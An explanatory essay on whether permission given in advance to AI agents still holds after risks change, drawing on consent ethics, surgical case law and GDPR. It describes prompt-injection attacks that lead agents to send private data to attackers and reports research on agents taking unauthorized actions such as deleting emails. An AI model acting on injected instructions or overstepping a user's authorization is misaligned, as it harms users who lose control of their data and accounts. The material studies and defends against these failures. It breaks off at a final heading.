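# Whether consent given in advance still holds after the risks change

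## What standing consent is and how an agent puts it in doubt

Standing consent is permission that a person gives once to cover later acts. A customer gives it when she agrees that her bank may share her data with other firms, and a user gives it when he tells an AI assistant that it may always send email. An advance decision is similar, except that the patient is refusing a treatment, for a time when she can no longer decide. In each case, the facts may change between the answer and the act that relies on it. Whether the old answer still counts is a familiar problem in medicine and law. AI assistants add a further difficulty, because an assistant can act on an earlier permission a second after reading a stranger's message, which the stranger may have written to steer it.

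### What consent does, and what makes it valid

Morally valid consent makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. The philosopher Angela Sun illustrates this with haircuts in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025). It is wrong to cut someone's hair without asking, but hairdressers don't wrong customers who have agreed to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction with a fixed form, in which A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain description of what B does. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has consented to that touch, by that doctor, for that reason. The same touch for another reason would require new consent.

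On the usual account, consent has this effect only if it is informed, voluntary and competent. Competence means being able to make the decision, which a young child or a very drunk adult may not be. Consent is not voluntary if someone extracts it by threatening to make the person seriously worse off. The information condition is the most disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must understand what she is authorizing. Other philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites, think it is enough that she had a fair chance to understand, even if she paid no attention.

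The conditions are stricter when the stakes are higher. A person needs to know more before surgery than before a haircut. According to the encyclopedia, the factors that make the conditions stricter include risk, the privacy of the body part concerned, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. So in medical ethics, the conditions already depend on facts about the person acting as well as facts about the act.

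### Saying yes to acts that have not happened yet

Consent to later acts leaves much more room for surprise than consent given moments before a single act. Sun concludes that consent to something later calls for more information than consent to the same thing now. In her example, a designer offers you a dress for a gala in a year's time, and you try it on and learn everything there is to know about it. You are then in a good position to agree to wear it today, but not to agree to wear it unaltered next year whatever happens, since your body or your taste may have changed by then.

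That doesn't make standing consent void. Bioethicists tend to disapprove of patients giving doctors unlimited permission, but since 2018 US federal regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorize its use in any future trial. And not every permission can be specific, because no description of an act covers every detail.

Most philosophical work on old permissions concerns people who change their minds. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why a refusal now overrides earlier consent, even though a promise remains binding once made. He answers that we are better off under this rule, because people consent too broadly and need to be able to withdraw, and because it is easier to find out what someone wants now than to reconstruct what she said last month. One of his examples is a standing permission: Antonio, in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's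 home whenever he likes. The two later become bitter enemies, and Antonio needs to be able to withdraw the permission.

Sun goes further and thinks that consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable. She leaves property out of her argument, however, and accepts that a gift can be final. An email account is closer to property than to a body, so conclusions from medicine may not apply to it unchanged.

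A bigger gap for present purposes is that the right to withdraw protects only a person who knows there is something to withdraw from. Antonio knows that the relationship has ended, but someone whose assistant read a suspicious message while she was at lunch doesn't know that anything has changed, so her silence is poor evidence that she still agrees. Three further terms help here. The scope of a permission is the acts, purposes and circumstances it covers. A permission lapses when it ends without anyone withdrawing it. Re-consent means asking the person again before relying on what she said earlier.

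### What an agent does with "always allow"

In this report, an agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, files, payments or a web browser. (In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another.) It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is done.

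After an agent requests a tool, the software can ask the user before running it. This check distinguishes the agent's authority, meaning what it may do on someone's behalf, from its ability. An agent with the login to a mailbox can send anything to anyone, even without the authority to do so.

Commercial assistants offer the choice in similar terms. Anthropic states that its assistant Claude can send, reply to and forward mail from a Gmail account and by default asks before each of these, except in a mode with fewer interruptions. Users can change the default, and 9to5Google pointed out when the feature appeared that a reply could then go out without the user seeing it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes "Allow once", which approves the current action, from "Always allow", which lets supported future actions run without repeated prompts. OpenAI, rather than the user,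 sets the exceptions to "Always allow". It withholds the option from actions that need additional safety review, and it names sending an email as an example of something that may need it.

When a user clicks "always", the software usually saves very little information. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compares a more careful permission system with the ordinary version, which it describes as unrestricted permission for a whole tool. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that the ones that save reusable approvals match later actions against such things as a tool's name, an exact command or the opening part of one, but not against the user's reason for saying yes. In 508 simulated attack cases, approvals saved from earlier, harmless tasks raised the attackers' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

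### Why reading can change what an agent does

Untrusted content is text or data from a source that has no right to instruct the agent, such as a web page or a stranger's email. Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in such content steer the agent that reads it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with the night's email. One message comes from an attacker, and the agent ends up sending him the user's bank statements. OpenAI adds that broad instructions make this easier than specific ones do. A standing permission is among the broadest instructions a user can give.

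The weakness comes from how the model takes in text. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares it to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on one channel, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. The phone company fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no second channel, so the user's request, the developer's rules and the supplier's email all arrive as one stream of text.

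In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Databases treat commands and stored values differently, so programmers could learn to keep the two apart permanently. Language models don't make that distinction, because they only predict the next piece of text.

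Developers do label each part of the stream as coming from the user or from a tool, and they train models to respect the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this works. They trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was treating a passage as coming from. In one conversation, the label made almost no difference. Passages in the style of a given source registered as coming from that source at 85 percent with the right label, 83 percent with no label and 85 percent with the wrong one. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where confusion about the source was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

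Agents do resist some attacks. In another of their tests, all but one of the models resisted a standard injection at least 98 percent of the time, but a differently written attack succeeded more than half the time against every model. Most of these models were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on the same texts, but a high score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits carried out working attacks on several real browser agents. Some of these attacks took private data from sites where the user was logged in.

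*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a model that never obeyed a stranger would probably not be enough, because false data can do damage even when the model follows no instructions in it. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email may still copy a wrong address out of it.

### Ana's assistant

Take a user called Ana. On Monday she tells her assistant that it may always send email for her. She says this because it sends the notes after her team's meetings, and she is tired of confirming them. On Thursday the assistant reads a message from a supplier and then proposes to send an email. There are three versions of what it proposes:

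- the usual notes, to the usual team;
- a signed contract, to an address that it found in the supplier's message;
- a reply about an invoice, to a supplier whose address really has changed.

Monday's consent looks valid. Ana is a competent adult and nobody forced her. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude warns users about hidden instructions when they first let it send mail, so she may also have been warned. Whether the warning left her informed depends on whether consent requires actual understanding or only a fair chance to understand. She had a fair chance, but she was thinking about meeting notes and probably did not grasp that she was also letting the assistant send contracts after reading strangers' mail.

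By Thursday, the world may have changed, with new facts, higher stakes or other recipients. The assistant may also have changed, if its judgement is now under someone else's influence. In the encyclopedia's terms, the first change concerns what B does and under what description, and the second concerns B. Both belong to the risk context, the facts that determine how much harm a permitted act could do, including who may be influencing the agent.

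The invoice case involves an innocent change in the world. In the notes case, the only change is in the assistant, which has read a supplier's message. The contract case may involve both. Ana could often spot a change in the world from the email itself, which would show the new recipient or attachment. The email may show no sign of a change in the assistant, so some designers attach a taint label, a mark recording that untrusted content has influenced the agent. The assistant would also find it hard to tell the invoice case from the contract case if the only evidence for the new address in both is the message that supplied it.

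A change in the one acting is not entirely new. Human secretaries also fall for fraudulent letters, and OpenAI itself likens prompt injection to phishing. This similarity is a reason to expect older law and ethics to be of some use. But a secretary who wrongly believes what a letter says still knows that her employer did not write it. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can confuse who is speaking and treat a stranger's sentence as having the user's authority.

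There are four answers to the question of what Monday's permission is worth on Thursday:

1. It holds until Ana withdraws it.
2. It lapses on any important change.
3. It continues in a narrower form.
4. It never covered the new case.

Under the first answer, the agent sends all three emails. Under the second, the outcome depends on what counts as important, and if reading a supplier's message counts, even the notes have to wait. Under the third, the agent could send the notes and hold the other two emails, but this would delay an honest reply about an invoice.

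The fourth needs no change. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act for patients, describes a case where a patient let the agent contact her primary care office and sign a form for that office. The agent later booked an evaluation with a wheelchair clinic, which her permission had never covered. Ana's contract may also fall outside the permission she gave. Monday's permission plainly covered her notes, though, and the doubt on Thursday is about the assistant that sends them.

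## Working out what the earlier permission covered

Many arguments about whether a permission has lapsed are really about what it covered. In a handbook chapter, *The Scope of Consent*, Neil Manson gives the example of a man who asks someone for a kiss, hears "yes" and leaves the room. He comes back twenty years later and says that he may have the kiss now, since he has already asked. The permission was only ever for a kiss there and then, so nothing had to happen in those twenty years to end it. Manson also asks about shorter absences, such as a week's holiday, a forty-minute bike ride and a trip round the block, which are harder to judge.

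If Monday's permission never covered contracts, the assistant had no permission to send one on Thursday, and nobody needs to show that the supplier's message ended that permission. If it did cover contracts, Ana needs some other reason why it no longer holds.

A permission that leaves details open still has limits. Manson compares it to a customer's request for five red apples, which doesn't specify the individual apples but doesn't cover green ones. Similarly, a donor who permits any future medical research hasn't permitted the sale of her data. Ana's instruction to "always send email" is just as open, and she never stated its limits.

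### Intention, communication and evidence

On one account, held by Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, consent is an attitude that can exist without anyone communicating it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, describes the corresponding view of scope, that an act falls within a person's consent if and only if she intends to release the other party from the duty not to do it. The argument for this view is that controlling whether you consent has little value unless you also control what you consent to.

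On this account, Ana's permission probably doesn't cover the contract. On Monday she was thinking about meeting notes. She may also have vaguely intended to cover whatever email came up, but it is hard to believe that this included signed contracts for addresses she had never seen. Only Ana can confirm what she intended, though, and she gave the permission so that the assistant could act without her.

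On another account, consent also requires communication. The giver must intend to permit the act, and the other party must correctly understand that she is permitting it. The reasoning is that you don't really control what other people do unless they act because you agreed. If Ana didn't mean to include contracts, her permission doesn't cover them on this account, however the assistant understood her. If she did, the answer depends on what the assistant understood by "always", and a product that saved only the name of the email tool has no record of that.

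Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, rejects both accounts and argues that scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret the consent. Woodard illustrates the objection to those accounts with an example in which she invites a friend to her summer house and says "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may still bring it, even if Woodard privately wanted no Labradors, because what she said in public counts for more than what she privately meant.

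A software company might like this argument, since Ana did say "always". But Dougherty counts much more than the words. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, gives the full principle. At a given time, an act by Y falls within the scope of X's consent if and only if:

- X has given consent by then and has not revoked it;
- the reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports the interpretation that X intends her consent to apply to that act;
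- the evidence that Y would have after making the checks he owes her also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence counts as reliable here if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the setting and what Y knows about X, and no single source automatically overrides the others. Woodard adds that how much support an interpretation needs depends partly on how bad the consequences of a misunderstanding would be.

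Ana's words suggest that the assistant may send the contract. But she gave the permission because she was tired of confirming meeting notes, and people usually want to see a contract before it goes out, which suggests that she didn't mean to include it. A contract in the wrong hands could be expensive, so the assistant should check first, for example by asking her or looking for the address in older correspondence. Until it has checked, the permission doesn't cover the contract. A claim in the supplier's message that Ana has already agreed to the new address should carry no weight, because she has no reason to accept a stranger's word as evidence of what she permitted.

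Because the principle applies at a particular time, the scope of a permission can change while the giver does nothing. The same email could be covered on Monday but not on Thursday because the evidence has changed. Many apparent lapses of permission would then be changes in its scope.

Ichikawa finds it strange that, on Dougherty's principle, what a patient has consented to can change without her doing anything. In one example, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and it is unclear whether she means to agree to a biopsy. The doctor finds out more about how she talks and becomes confident that she did. Dougherty's principle implies that her consent didn't cover the biopsy before the doctor looked into it, but did afterwards. Ichikawa would say that she consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure. On this view, a doctor who skips the check treats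 her carelessly but doesn't operate on her without consent.

On both views, the assistant should check before it sends the contract. The views differ only if it sends the contract without checking and Ana turns out to have wanted it sent. Dougherty would have to say that the assistant acted without permission, and Ichikawa that it had permission and was reckless. This difference might matter to someone assigning blame afterwards, but I doubt it matters much to a designer.

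Woodard's more practical objection is that the principle is very hard to apply. Someone has to gather facts about convention, history and personality and weigh them against the burden of finding out more, whereas the philosopher's examples already include those facts. A language model could attempt this for Ana, but it would rely on the same judgement that the supplier's message may have distorted.

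What a permission covers may also depend on who should have mentioned its limits. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of anything Scottish who lets a clinician take her blood and says nothing about syringes. If consent has to be a public act, a clinician who uses a Scottish syringe doesn't wrong her, because she could easily have mentioned such an unusual limit. It isn't obvious that excluding contracts is an unusual limit on "always send email", because people haven't had these assistants long enough to agree on what "always" includes.

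### Surgeons who found something else

Courts have had to decide what a patient has permitted when a surgeon finds something unexpected that the patient said nothing about. Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about her right ear, and agreed to an operation on it. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear, found it in worse condition than the right, and operated on it instead. The operation was skilful, but she claimed it had greatly impaired her hearing. A jury awarded her $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive.

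In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a patient who weighs the risks and agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Operating without that authority was an assault even if the surgeon, Williams, meant well and operated competently, although the benefit to the patient and Williams's good faith could affect the damages. The court said that in an emergency a surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim, or extend an agreed operation if he discovers something during it that would endanger the patient's life or health. But Williams had found the trouble in the patient's left ear in a separate examination, after deciding that the agreed operation on her right ear was unnecessary, and the court left a jury to decide whether the left ear was an emergency.

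The second jury awarded $3,500. When the case returned to the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), the judges pointed out that Williams had noticed an obstruction in the left ear at the start and did nothing about it for nearly three weeks. He had plenty of time to investigate it and ask Mohr.

Phoebe Kennedy agreed to have her appendix out. During the operation, her surgeon, Fountain Parrott, found enlarged cysts on her ovaries and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, in her leg, and sued. In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld the dismissal of her case. The court said that in major internal surgery, judges should read consent as general unless there is proof to the contrary. It held that the surgeon may treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgement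 requires it, the patient can't consent at the time, and nobody who could consent for her is immediately available.

The court explained that the stricter rule came from a time when patients were awake during operations and surgeons could ask for their consent. Anaesthesia made that impossible, and also meant surgeons often couldn't complete a diagnosis until they had made the incision. Parrott could have asked Kennedy only by closing the incision and waiting for her to recover.

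Anaesthesia doesn't fully explain why the cases came out differently, because Mohr was unconscious too. The Minnesota court assumes a patient hasn't agreed to an operation nobody mentioned, unless there is an emergency, while the North Carolina court assumes she has if it is within the area of the incision and she didn't say otherwise. Even so, the North Carolina rule would probably not have protected Williams from liability, because he never carried out the operation on the right ear and so had no original incision to work within.

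Criticism of Kennedy is also relevant to Ana's problem. *Liability of a Surgeon for the Extension of an Authorized Operation*, a 1956 note in the Duke Bar Journal, objects that a test of good surgical practice would let surgeons set the limits of their own authority. Patients mostly don't know what surgeons customarily do, so it is a fiction that they agreed to it. The note instead proposes a test based on how much risk the extension adds and whether the patient loses the use of part of her body. Because most patients benefit from a surgeon's discretion, it would generally require patients who want a narrow operation to say so, except when the extension does actual harm.

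Ana's assistant has a weaker excuse than Parrott, because Ana is awake and a contract can usually wait an hour. The Supreme Court of North Carolina also borrowed an argument from an earlier New Jersey case, that the surgeon represents the unconscious patient because she chose him and trusted his judgement. That argument works only if the representative uses his own judgement, and an assistant that has just read an attacker's email may be acting on the attacker's.

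British practice today is closer to Minnesota's. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates the UK's doctors, tells them to adjust their approach to the urgency, complexity and risk of each decision. Its current guidance, *Decision making and consent*, took effect in November 2020 and has separate paragraphs for emergencies. *Consent in adults*, from the medical and dental defence organization MDDUS, describes the emergency rule. A doctor may go ahead if the patient can't consent, the treatment is needed to save her life and the doctor can't find out what she would want. The treatment should restrict her rights and future choices as little as possible.

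Hospitals write a similar limit into their consent forms. On the NHS Wales form (2024), the patient accepts that surgeons will add other procedures only to save her life or prevent serious harm to her health. It is unclear whether that wording would cover Kennedy's cysts, which were slightly under an inch across and might have become dangerous later. The University Hospitals Birmingham form also has a space where the patient can list procedures she doesn't want done without further discussion, even if she might die, which is close to an advance decision. Filling it in gets likely surprises discussed while she can still answer.

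### What the software keeps

Permission prompts in AI products rarely include anything like that discussion. The coding agents described earlier save a tool's name, an exact command or the first part of a command. A rule that matches a tool's name covers every recipient and every attachment. A rule that matches an exact command is much narrower but stops working when a filename changes, so the user has to approve the new version too. A rule that matches the first part of a command can be extremely broad, even though it looks like a compromise between the other two.

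For example, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write a rule that lets matching shell commands run without a permission prompt. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits more than it may appear to, because such a command can run a program written in the Python programming language, including one that deletes or uploads files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common such rules are. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. Anthropic doesn't say whether these two percentages are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched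 off.

I don't think these rules tell us much about what people meant to permit. *Options, Not Clicks* reports that 13 of the 16 people screened for a study said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. On the intention account, someone who saves a rule this way permits far less than the rule matches. On Dougherty's account, the click is some evidence of consent, but a company that knows why people click can't reasonably treat it as strong evidence.

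In auto mode, where a separate classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Anthropic also suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because matching commands would skip the review. The suspended rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrower rules still let matching commands run without the classifier's review.

### Leaving the limits to the agent

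A human assistant given a vague instruction would often work out its limits herself, and perhaps an AI agent could too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They describe a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but the agent has done something she didn't authorize.

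The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which acts would exceed the instruction. The agent was able to perform those acts but could finish without them. It could also ask a simulated user questions. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, made 6,864 runs in total.

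The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the combinations, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. Completing the task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its limits, since 19.1 percent of the completed runs included an unauthorized act.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious prompt injections (23.5 versus 17.6 percent). So an agent may misread the scope of a permission even when nobody is attacking it. Prompt injection could still be the greater danger, because the benchmark used a limited set of attacks and a determined attacker can keep trying new ones.

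Zhang, Li and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That seems too strong to me. They started from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and their tasks put pressure on the agent, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. It could also be higher in some respects, because they counted only the unauthorized acts they had listed in advance, and the tasks were short.

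Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. This is a correlation, and the models that ask more may be more careful in other ways. An agent that has misunderstood its limits may also not realize there is anything to ask about, which is a reason to put the check outside the agent.

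### How ConLeash checks a call

ConLeash does this. It sits between the agent and its tools, and compares each tool call with what the user has approved before. *Options, Not Clicks* describes every call by four things:

- **Input location:** where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or the whole computer.
- **Destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's working memory, an internal network or the public internet.
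- **Sensitivity:** whether the data comes from something that the user has marked as sensitive.
- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs code.

Together these four descriptions form a boundary. Write $s$ for a new call's input location, $d$ for its destination, $p$ for its sensitivity and $E$ for its set of effects, and add a star for the same things in a boundary that the user has approved. The call fits inside the approved boundary only if all four of these hold:

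$$s \preceq s^*, \quad d \preceq d^*, \quad p \preceq p^*, \quad E \subseteq E^*$$

Here $\preceq$ means "is no broader than", and the last condition means that every effect of the call is among the approved ones. If a user has let the agent read ordinary files in a project folder, the permission covers reading one of those files but not deleting it, because the user approved only reading.

The process runs as follows:

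1. The user can set fixed prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from a certain folder to outsiders. ConLeash turns them into rules that later approvals can't override.
2. When the agent requests a tool, a language model translates the call into the four descriptions.
3. A logic program, with no language model involved, compares the result with the saved rules. It blocks a call that breaks a prohibition, passes one that fits an approved boundary, and refers anything else to the user. If the most specific rules that apply disagree, it also asks.
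4. The prompt offers several widths of permission, for example this file, this folder or the whole project. ConLeash saves the one that the user picks.
5. After the call runs, ConLeash updates its record of which data is sensitive. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, the compressed copy counts as sensitive too.

On Monday, Ana would have more options than "once" and "always". She might let the assistant send files from her meeting-notes folder to the five people on her team. On Thursday, the assistant sends the notes because they fall within that permission. The contract comes from another folder and is going to another address, so ConLeash asks her first. If she had prohibited sending contracts outside the company, ConLeash would block the email without asking. It also asks about the reply to the supplier whose address really has changed. ConLeash can't distinguish an honest change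 of address from a dishonest one, but asking gives Ana a chance to check.

A lot depends on which option Ana picks. Every address on the public internet counts as the same kind of destination, so the four descriptions don't distinguish a colleague's outside account from a stranger's. Only the finer limit on named recipients does. If she chose something much wider on Monday because she was in a hurry, the contract could go out on Thursday.

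The notes pass ConLeash's check whether or not the assistant has read a malicious message. *Options, Not Clicks* uses the word "taint" for sensitive data, not for the influence of untrusted content. If the supplier's message has led the assistant to put a false bank account number in the notes, ConLeash still allows the email because the folder and the recipients are the approved ones.

### How well it works

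The developers tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions containing 3,538 tool calls for real services such as Gmail and Slack. It passed 98.3 percent of the harmless calls and caught 99.4 percent of the escalations, meaning calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. It caught every call that crossed an approved boundary. The escalations it missed violated users' fixed prohibitions, some of which its rule language couldn't express. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events because it had no way to describe an outsider's email domain.

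These are very good results, but a language model wrote the sessions, and the researchers worked out the right answers by simulating the same kind of consent process that ConLeash uses. So the test mostly shows that ConLeash applies its own definition of a boundary consistently, not that users would draw the boundary in the same place. Small error rates also add up over a long task. ConLeash got every decision right in only 82.6 percent of sessions that used several services, and many of its mistakes were unnecessary prompts.

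The team also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. By the researchers' count, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. A saved "always allow" for the tool caught none. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it is designed to spot dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has approved. In one session, the agent was working in one project when it deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

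In the user study, the 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. The permissions they saved with ConLeash had limits, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they were less cautious. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The group was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and each person did only nine tasks, so the study can't show whether people would still choose sensible boundaries after months of prompts.

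ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each call correctly, and *Options, Not Clicks* acknowledges that a wrong description can lead to a missed prompt. ConLeash's rules can't include a time limit such as "allow for today", and they don't record the user's reason for giving permission. Ana's permission to send files from the notes folder to her team would therefore remain after the project ended and the meetings stopped.

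## Setting a purpose and an end date when permission is given

ConLeash has nowhere to save Ana's reason for saying yes or an end date for her permission, though she could easily have given both on Monday. European data protection law requires a purpose for consent to be valid, and some financial rules and phone systems add a time limit.

### Purpose first

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Consent is one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear action. "Specific" means that the person agrees to particular purposes. For example, a customer who lets a shop use her phone number for delivery updates hasn't agreed to advertising calls.

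Article 5(1)(b) adds a rule called purpose limitation, which applies whatever the legal ground. An organization must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and it may not go on to use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the organization must consider if it wants to use data for a new purpose without asking for consent:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one;
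- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- how sensitive the data is;
- what the new use could mean for the person;
- what safeguards exist, such as encryption.

A gym that holds members' email addresses for billing could probably use them to announce new opening hours. Selling its attendance records to a health insurer would be hard to justify on almost every point.

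Asking for consent once may be enough, but an organization needs new and specific consent if it changes or adds a purpose, according to Guidelines 05/2020 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under the guidelines, an organization that relied on consent also can't switch to a different legal ground if that consent turns out to be defective.

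Suppose Ana's assistant had saved her purpose on Monday as "send the project meeting notes to the team". Under the Board's rule, the assistant would have to ask her again about both the contract and the reply about the invoice. A test like the one in Article 6(4) would be more flexible, but someone would have to weigh the five factors. If the assistant weighed them, it would do so just after reading the supplier's message.

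A stated purpose helps only if it rules something out. "Help me with my work" would cover all three emails. The Board similarly won't let organizations use vague descriptions to avoid specifying a purpose for research.

### Keeping a record and taking consent back

Article 7(1) makes the organization responsible for proving that the person consented. For consent given online, the Board suggests keeping information about the session, a description of how the consent process worked at the time, and a copy of what the person saw. Showing that the website was set up correctly isn't enough. A coding agent that saves only the first part of a command would have trouble meeting this standard, because nobody could later tell what the user thought she was approving.

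Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. In one of the Board's examples, a music festival sells tickets online and asks buyers to answer yes or no to marketing. To withdraw consent, they have to phone a call centre between 8am and 5pm on a working day. The call is free, but the festival still breaks the rule, since agreeing took one click at any hour. The Board treats easy withdrawal as part of what makes consent valid, so making withdrawal difficult also calls into question the consent the festival collected.

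When someone withdraws consent, whatever the organization has already lawfully done with their data remains lawful, but it must stop, and it must delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. An email assistant can also stop sending emails, but it can't recall the ones it has already sent, so the right to withdraw is worth much less to Ana after the contract has gone out.

### How long consent lasts

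The GDPR sets no time limit on consent. According to the European Data Protection Board, how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and what the person expects. If the processing changes considerably, the original consent is no longer valid and the organization must ask again. The Board also recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, but only as good practice.

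So the age of a consent doesn't by itself determine whether it is valid. When the GDPR replaced an older directive in 2018, the Board applied the same reasoning to consents given under the directive. Those that met the new standard stayed in force, but organizations had to renew any that they had no record of or had obtained through pre-ticked boxes.

More surprisingly, the Board lets a parent's consent to an online service's use of a young child's data outlast the parent's right to decide. When the child reaches the age at which she can decide for herself, the consent remains valid if she does nothing. The service must tell her that she can withdraw it, but it doesn't have to stop using the data while it waits for her answer. A considerable change in the processing ends consent, but this change in who is entitled to decide does not, even though it looks very large.

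An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the organization that wants to continue is usually the first to judge whether its processing has changed considerably. A fixed end date would be cruder, but the organization couldn't dispute it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising parts of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (the law behind cookie banners) and other digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part about data is still a proposal. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Until the two agree, the consent rules described above stay as they are.

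The governments' text would mostly reduce how often websites have to ask. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a closed list of six purposes for which cookies would need no consent. They include counting a site's audience, measuring advertisements matched only to the page being read and, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, keeping the user's device secure. Cornelißen adds that companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. Many companies already rely on that ground for training, but the legality of doing so is disputed.

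The text would also require a site that gets a refusal to wait at least four months before asking again, but it doesn't limit how long consent lasts. The wait is meant to stop sites from wearing people down with repeated requests. Any system of renewals has the same problem, because people who see the same question too often stop reading it.

The Commission had also wanted websites to obey an automatic browser signal, so that people could set their preferences once instead of answering every banner. The governments dropped this idea in a June 2026 draft, after what PPC Land calls intense industry lobbying in which Google played a central role. With such a signal, users would have answered in advance for thousands of sites they had never visited. This would have worked well for people who always refuse, but for people who sometimes agree, it would have been hard to reconcile with the requirement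 that consent be specific.

### When nobody knows the purpose yet

Purpose limitation is hardest to apply to medical research. A hospital that stores blood samples today can't list the studies that scientists will want to do in twenty years, and it may be unable to find the donors by then. For this reason, Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before its articles, says that people should be able to consent to certain areas of scientific research if the research keeps to recognized ethical standards.

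The Board reads the recital narrowly. Researchers who can't state the full purpose at the start should ask for consent to the stages they know about, and ask again before each later stage. They can also publish a research plan and keep participants informed as the work develops, so that they know enough to decide whether to withdraw. Sensitive data, such as health records, requires an even stricter reading.

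In the US, the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, allows "broad consent" for storing identifiable samples and data and using them in later studies. The consent form must describe the types of research that might take place, the kinds of institution that might do it and how long the storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely. If people won't be told about particular studies, the form must say so and add that they might have refused some of them. If someone declines broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive the need for their consent to the same kind of use.

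A date that may be "indefinite" isn't much of a limit, but at least the donor can see that there isn't one.

EU law favours research to some extent, because Article 5(1)(b) presumes that further research use is not incompatible with the original purpose. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have gone further by treating such use as compatible without the test in Article 6(4).

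### The Havasupai samples

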